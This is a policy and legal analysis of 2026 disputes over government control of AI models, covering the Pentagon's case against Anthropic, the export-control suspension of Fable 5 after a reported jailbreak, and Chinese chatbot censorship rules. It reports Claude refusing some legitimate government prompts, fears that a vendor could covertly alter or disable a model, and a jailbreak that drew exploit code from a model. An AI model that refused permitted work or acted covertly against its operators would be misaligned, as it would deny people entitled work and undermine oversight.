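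In 2025, Claude's ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected bad faith. The appeals court in Washington noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users wanted, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Claude Gov had fewer of these restrictions. It kept a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

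The proposed term would not by itself have removed refusals Claude had learned in training. Hegseth's public demand for "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose is broader and might also cover such refusals. But the court record contains no demand that Anthropic retrain Claude or rewrite its constitution.

Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Officials did not formally ask him to stop speaking publicly, but they cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to consider the company dangerous.

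### The fear that a vendor would alter its model

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if it thought someone had crossed its red lines, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, then wanted an "approval role" in operations, then became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally when one of its executives questioned how the military was using Claude in an active operation.

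Several of these claims looked weaker once Anthropic could answer them. A Claude model on a military system doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. To change the model, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The "approval role" was, as Michael recalled it, an offer to consider exceptions to the two prohibitions if officials telephoned. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

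The government's lawyers then stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model in the middle of an operation. Their remaining concern was that the company might secretly change a model before delivering it, so that the model followed Anthropic's own "moral and policy judgments". This was the part of the dispute closest to Claude's values. Every developer builds some moral judgements into a model during post-training, and a buyer can't see them by inspecting the finished product. Testing helps, but it can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

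The worry is reasonable, though it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a better case than Michael did. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face real uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A Lawfare analysis that found serious legal faults in the designation also accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability.

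A presidential memorandum in June dealt with the risk more directly. It barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved first, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The rule covers all vendors, whatever their opinions, and the Pentagon could have proposed a similar contract term in March. It also gives officials new leverage, because a developer that wants to change when its military model refuses a request may now need their approval.

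### The California ruling

Hegseth had used two laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026). One designation rested on section 3252, a defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal district court in San Francisco. That case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The other rested on section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit. According to Lawfare, the government had publicly used these powers only once before.

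Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation is protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was taking part in a public debate about how governments should use AI.

Lin looked mainly at officials' written statements to decide whether that speech had caused the government's actions. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among his reasons. The government then had to show that it would have given the same treatment to a company that refused quietly, and Lin found that it had failed to show this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain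 concern. Hegseth first threatened a designation after newspapers had reported the dispute.

Lin also drew on the government's new argument about future models. She reasoned that if Anthropic could still tamper with the next version of Claude after signing, then signing would not have protected it from punishment, so its refusal to sign could not explain the punishment. This inference is weaker than the rest, because a company that willingly accepted the term would have given officials less reason to suspect it of sabotage.

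The designation also failed on other grounds. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read as covering secret acts and not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

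The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were less receptive, and in April they refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block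 US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas and Rao in the majority. They accepted two of the three elements of retaliation. The First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, Katsas wrote in a passage that Volokh posted on Reason, and excluding Claude was plainly a serious enough penalty. But the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential to national security, not because of Anthropic's speech.

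Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in the $200 million award and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Officials acted only when he finally turned down the term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's angry post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether official action is lawful. He also thought the post was mostly about the contract, since Hegseth complained about how Anthropic did business and about its "veto power" over operations.

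The majority also held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. Stanciuc reports that the majority pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

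Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She said the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Because she decided that the law didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't need to reach the free-speech question. Frazier takes a similar view in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower meaning.

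On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nothing suggests "hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse expected it to grant a rehearing, because the full court had undone three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

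Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin ruled against the parallel designation and the wider bans. The courts disagree partly because they reviewed different actions. Katsas considered why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, while Lin also had to consider why the president told the Treasury to stop using it.

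### Whether refusing a term expresses a view

For most products, Katsas's distinction between refusing a contract term and expressing an opinion is easy to apply. Suppose a drone maker won't fit weapons to its aircraft and publishes an essay explaining why. An army that needs armed drones would buy from someone else even if the essay had never been published. If the essay protected the drone maker from losing the contract, any supplier could turn a commercial disagreement into a free-speech case by publishing its reasons.

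The disputed term also left Anthropic free to say what it liked. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding rule because it required HIV charities to adopt an official opinion on prostitution. The Pentagon's term governed what a customer could do with a product, and did not require Anthropic to agree that autonomous weapons were safe. Under the Court's reasoning, the Pentagon was probably entitled to insist on the term and to use another supplier when Anthropic refused.

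Anthropic's best answer is that it had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, so it was not trying to keep the contract. A buyer who can't agree on terms normally walks away without declaring the seller a threat to national security. To conclude from a refused term that Anthropic was such a threat, officials had to judge its intentions, and much of their evidence was what the company had said. They therefore treated its opinions as signs of danger, even if nobody meant to punish it for holding them.

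Officials may sometimes use a supplier's words in this way. If Amodei had written that Anthropic would sabotage Claude in a war it disapproved of, no court would expect the Pentagon to ignore him. But in his statement of 26 February he said nearly the opposite, that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

If a company had refused the same term but said nothing in public, the Pentagon would almost certainly have dropped its contract, and might have kept its products off classified systems too. It is much harder to believe that the president would have ordered every civilian agency to stop using its chatbot, or that Hegseth would have forbidden contractors to deal with the company at all. Katsas's explanation is therefore plausible for the exclusion he was reviewing, but poor for the wider measures. Even for the exclusion it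 is incomplete, because in the passage on Reason he answers Hegseth's post but does not address Michael's complaints about the press, which were part of the official justification.

The answer might also change if officials demanded changes to the model and not just the contract. An order to train away a refusal would raise a harder free-speech question, because writing a model specification is closer to an editorial choice than setting a usage policy is. Neither court had to decide that question, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the risk. Under that reasoning, officials might exclude a developer that had signed the "all lawful uses" term if its model still declined some tasks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of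 Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less idea of what counts as a supply-chain risk.

### Rival developers and public opinion

Hegseth's January directive applied the same term to every AI supplier, including Anthropic's competitors. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. He made this claim while negotiating, and it doesn't show what each vendor signed.

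OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon was collapsing. Lin's order mentions the deal only in passing, without setting out its terms, but quotes an internal memorandum, later leaked, in which Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". Amodei was describing a rival at a very bad time for his own company, so his verdict is weak evidence of how well the layer works. Still, the arrangement suggests that a developer may be able to accept broad contract language while keeping some limits in the software. Such limits could survive a lawful-use clause, at least until they interfered with something the military wanted.

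Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it at the D.C. Circuit. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians, free-speech groups and 149 former judges also filed in support. The court listed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and only Thayer's supporting the government. The briefs show that the designation alarmed a wide range of people who follow such cases, but those who file briefs are self-selected, and the public may see the matter differently.

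Over a hundred business clients told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But the judges who declined to suspend the designation in April had some evidence that Anthropic's refusal had improved its public standing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government later cited the company's rising revenue and valuation to argue that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic for most of that time.

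Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could resist because most of its customers were outside defence, whereas Paramount needed one regulator's consent to complete its sale. The pressure had some effect, since Anthropic had offered to give up most of its military usage restrictions before it refused to go further. The Pentagon found that it could manage without Claude. According to Constantin, its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other systems and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

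## US government control over the release of new models in 2026

Between April and August 2026, US officials gained influence over whether anyone could use certain new models. This went further than the Pentagon's power to stop using Claude, which left Anthropic's other customers free to carry on. Officials relied on requests, a voluntary testing scheme and, in Anthropic's case, export-control law. No statute required developers to get a licence before release. All the publicly known conditions concerned security, and one led a model to refuse more user requests.

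### Requests and a voluntary framework

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and let about 50 organisations test it through a programme called Project Glasswing. At the end of April, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more organisations, but the White House had told the company it disagreed.

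The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons for the objection. Officials feared misuse, and a small group of outsiders had got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own access. The second reason is more a customer's complaint than a safety concern. Neither article mentions a legal order behind the objection.

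President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because these partners can get the model first.

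The order disclaims licensing only narrowly, providing that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause expressly preserves the powers that other laws give agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days after the order. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

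### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and had about 90 minutes to comply.

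Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, would have needed a licence to use either model.

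The rule applied to foreigners, so American citizens could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and that other public models could find the same flaws.

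Anthropic's later tests supported this. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

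Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a particular company by letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can send this letter to one developer without sending it to competitors.

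It was doubtful that either power covered the restrictions. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked the power. Lutnick had also used a regulation about foreign military intelligence to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the underlying fear a factual basis.

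By the end of June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive, and four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested rival models against that standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the directive went out.

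### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

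Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a filter that screens both requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

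The new classifier also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably safe, so that a user who got past them would still not be close to anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got only as far as this safety margin. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to debug a login page may now get an answer from the weaker model, because the request looks like a search for security holes.

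This is a clear case of approval leverage changing an AI model's refusals. Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak anyway, since it regularly updates its filters, but it considered the behaviour routine defensive work and had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the department quickly. It announced a change to a filter, but no change to Claude's constitution or to the values it trains into its models.

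In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick says Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more detailed. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and advance copies of its reports on how attackers misuse its models, although it did not promise officials a veto over publication.

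These promises resemble Skydance's to the FCC, because each agency relied on the company's commitments when it gave its consent. Lutnick can enforce Anthropic's promises more directly, because his department may reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the detailed terms of the commitments have not been disclosed.

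### The limits on GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to check that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

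OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It said it had accepted the limit as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's polite request as more than a request, because its main rival had lost two models in one evening two weeks earlier.

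After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the model would launch publicly on 9 July. A source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on GPT-5.6). This is formally correct, but in practice OpenAI had held back a finished product for about two weeks because the government asked it to, and released it once officials were satisfied.

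### Security conditions and political ones

Officials restricted who could use these models, tested their hacking abilities and safeguards, and obtained promises to share information about threats. No published condition on any of the releases concerned political content or a model's values. The only known change to a model's answers affected cybersecurity requests. OpenAI described filters for cyberattacks and biological misuse, but presented them as its own precautions.

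Other evidence also suggests that the government had a genuine security concern. Commerce acted on a specific technical report, and CAISI tested the repair. Anthropic publicly disputed the directive on the evening it arrived, and OpenAI criticised the limits on GPT-5.6 while complying with them. If officials had demanded friendlier answers about the president, at least one of the companies might well have complained about that too, or an employee might have leaked the demand.

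Too little is public, however, to rule out a government demand to change the models' political answers. Anthropic's detailed commitments are secret, and a company that had changed its model's answers to get a suspension lifted would have little reason to admit it. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the change. They could compare Fable 5's answers to political questions from before and after the suspension, but the public had used the original version for only three days. GPT-5.6 had no earlier public version for comparison, so if officials obtained a change before its release, most users would have seen only the altered model.

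The voluntary framework makes checking even harder. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

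The cyber test and the threshold for coverage are classified, reasonably, because publishing them could help attackers. The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials could publish the subjects on which they may set conditions without revealing any test questions. If the list contained only cyberattacks and weapons, a developer that received a demand about election answers could cite the list in objecting.

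Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that the administration is deciding which models companies may release, when and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". The group also wants the terms of participation, the names of the companies taking part and any contracts, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. If there is a condition on content, it is most likely to be in those records. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

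Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. It argues that, given the administration's treatment of critics and its order on "woke AI", it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding unconstitutional changes to content as a condition of release. The article describes how this could happen but offers no evidence that it has. The same secrecy would also make it hard for the administration to disprove a false accusation.

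### Export controls as a way to discipline developers

In October, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, described export controls in broader terms than Lutnick's letter had. When an interviewer asked whether they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said yes (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael is also a vice chair of a new White House AI task force, where he is responsible for the government's relationship with the developers.

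Michael gave the June directive as an example. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a model that the government knew was jailbroken, and was under export controls within two hours. That would answer one of the House members' questions, because it means officials asked Anthropic to act before imposing the controls. Anthropic has not mentioned such a request in its public statements. If Michael is right, the directive looks more like an emergency response to a company that would not act. But the regulation Lutnick used concerns the risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence, not a company's unwillingness to cooperate.

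Michael was talking about security, and in his reported remarks he did not threaten any developer over its model's opinions. His comments could still matter in a later case. Suppose a developer declined an official's request to change how its chatbot describes the president, and Commerce then restricted its newest model over a jailbreak that also worked on rival models. Under *Vullo*, even a real security flaw would not excuse the department if it had used the flaw to punish speech. The developer could cite an official's statement that export controls keep companies in line to help show how it had understood the request.

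Lutnick was similarly vague when he said of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He probably meant the security commitments, but a developer could take him to mean that market access depends partly on good relations with the administration.

The case for some government check on releases is strong. A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws can harm hospitals and banks that never chose to use it, and the developer would bear only part of that harm. Intelligence agencies may know about threats that the developer does not. Fable 5 was released two months after Mythos was announced, and Congress rarely passes a complicated law that quickly. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American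 Progress, though critical, accepts that the action in June may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

But this argument supports an emergency power better than it supports what followed. An official who fears an imminent attack may need to suspend a model immediately, but three weeks later has time to give reasons, apply the standard to rival models with the same abilities and let the company reply. Lutnick had dealt with the emergency by 30 June, yet he kept an open-ended right to reimpose the controls on one company. Before the directive, Heath had warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the executive order relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded, much like the Center for American Progress, that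 the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval.

Existing law gave Commerce an option that would leave officials less discretion. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control covering every model with those features. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked. A published threshold could quickly become outdated, and attackers might learn from it which abilities officials fear most, but neither problem requires the department to keep the rest of its rules secret.

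### Grounds for refusal in three federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would put this power into law, but none had passed into law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bills differ in how they would apply danger as a ground for refusing a release.

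Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like Paramount, a developer could be harmed by waiting for a decision even if the regulator never found a danger. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a refusal under it would presumably depend on the regulator's judgement of the particular model.

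The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That could give officials a reason to hold back a model that advanced too far beyond the last one, even if nobody had shown how it would cause harm.

None of these grounds is political on its face. How much that protects developers depends on how the final text defines danger. An official could stretch a phrase like "harm to the public" to cover a chatbot's view of an election, but could not easily do the same with a list of harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights are speech.

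## China's registration system for chatbots

China already requires government clearance before a chatbot is released to the public, as the strictest of the bills in Congress would. Its rules explicitly make political content part of the decision. Chinese models refuse or slant answers about Chinese politics far more often than American ones do. Some of that behaviour is built into the models and persists when people abroad download them, although further training can remove much of it.

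### Who has to register

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, joined other agencies in issuing the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms "the nation's image" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). The last prohibition is so broad that it could cover even an accurate report of a mining disaster.

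The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translated by Sidley) don't apply to organisations that offer no such services to the public in mainland China. Under article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. A general-purpose chatbot almost inevitably fits that description. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model register the app with a local regulator instead.

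An earlier, harsher draft would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final text leaves penalties to other laws, but the CAC can still fine a company or shut it down.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered 435 apps, MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of those services had filed that year. Another 48 services and 46 apps followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more services and 49 more apps for March and April, which brought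 the totals to 868 services and 530 apps.

Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Two months is still a long wait in this industry, and a company receiving individual guidance has a strong incentive to follow it.

The CAC also supervises services after launch. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first stage of a new campaign had dealt with more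 than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure covers many kinds of violation, so little can be inferred from it about political content.

### The tests

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration, so a developer that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

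| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under socialist values and range from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others are commercial or personal harms, such as disclosing trade secrets or invading someone's privacy. Developers must update the question banks monthly and keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly. They may not train on any source in which more than 5 per cent of sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy".

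To pass, a chatbot can answer no more than 15 of 300 sampled questions that it is supposed to refuse, and can refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it is supposed to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by blocking politics altogether. If a user asks how China's legislature works, the chatbot should reply without harming the national image. The easiest way to do both is to give something close to the official account.

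The 90 per cent test applies to what the model itself produces, before any other program processes it. A developer that relied entirely on an output filter would fail if its unfiltered model answered too freely, so the standard gives developers a reason to build the restrictions into post-training. It is unclear how strictly officials apply the test. CSET doubts that the standard's tougher provisions are enforceable in such a competitive industry. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry, so leading developers presumably thought they could meet its thresholds.

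### Refusals and errors

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions covered subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent.

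Some answers were also completely wrong. DeepSeek's error rate was about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models whose accuracy the researchers measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu might believe this, whereas users can see from a refusal that something is missing.

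The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That larger gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 measures took effect. This fits with regulation having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu say their design can't establish the cause. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

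Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and used a better comparison. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0 per cent when set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent when set in a fictional place. A model that was simply cautious about politics would have refused at similar rates in all three settings.

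American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. They may have learned that organising is riskier in China. The Chinese models also refused 53.7 per cent of requests, across all settings, to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests merely to express support. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censorship of social media targeted collective action more than criticism.

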